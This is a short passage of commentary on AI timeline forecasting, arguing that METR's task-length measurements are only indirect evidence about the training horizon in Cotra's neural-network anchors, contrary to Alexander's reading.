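Alexander treats the task lengths that METR measures as closely related to the horizon in Cotra's neural-network anchors. He thinks METR's results rule out a horizon of seconds, and he doubts that AGI will need one of years, because most human projects take less than a year or can be split into tasks that do. But Cotra's horizon concerns the feedback that a model gets during training. A model could learn mostly from short examples and still complete tasks that take people days, so METR's results are only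 indirect evidence about which of her anchors is right.
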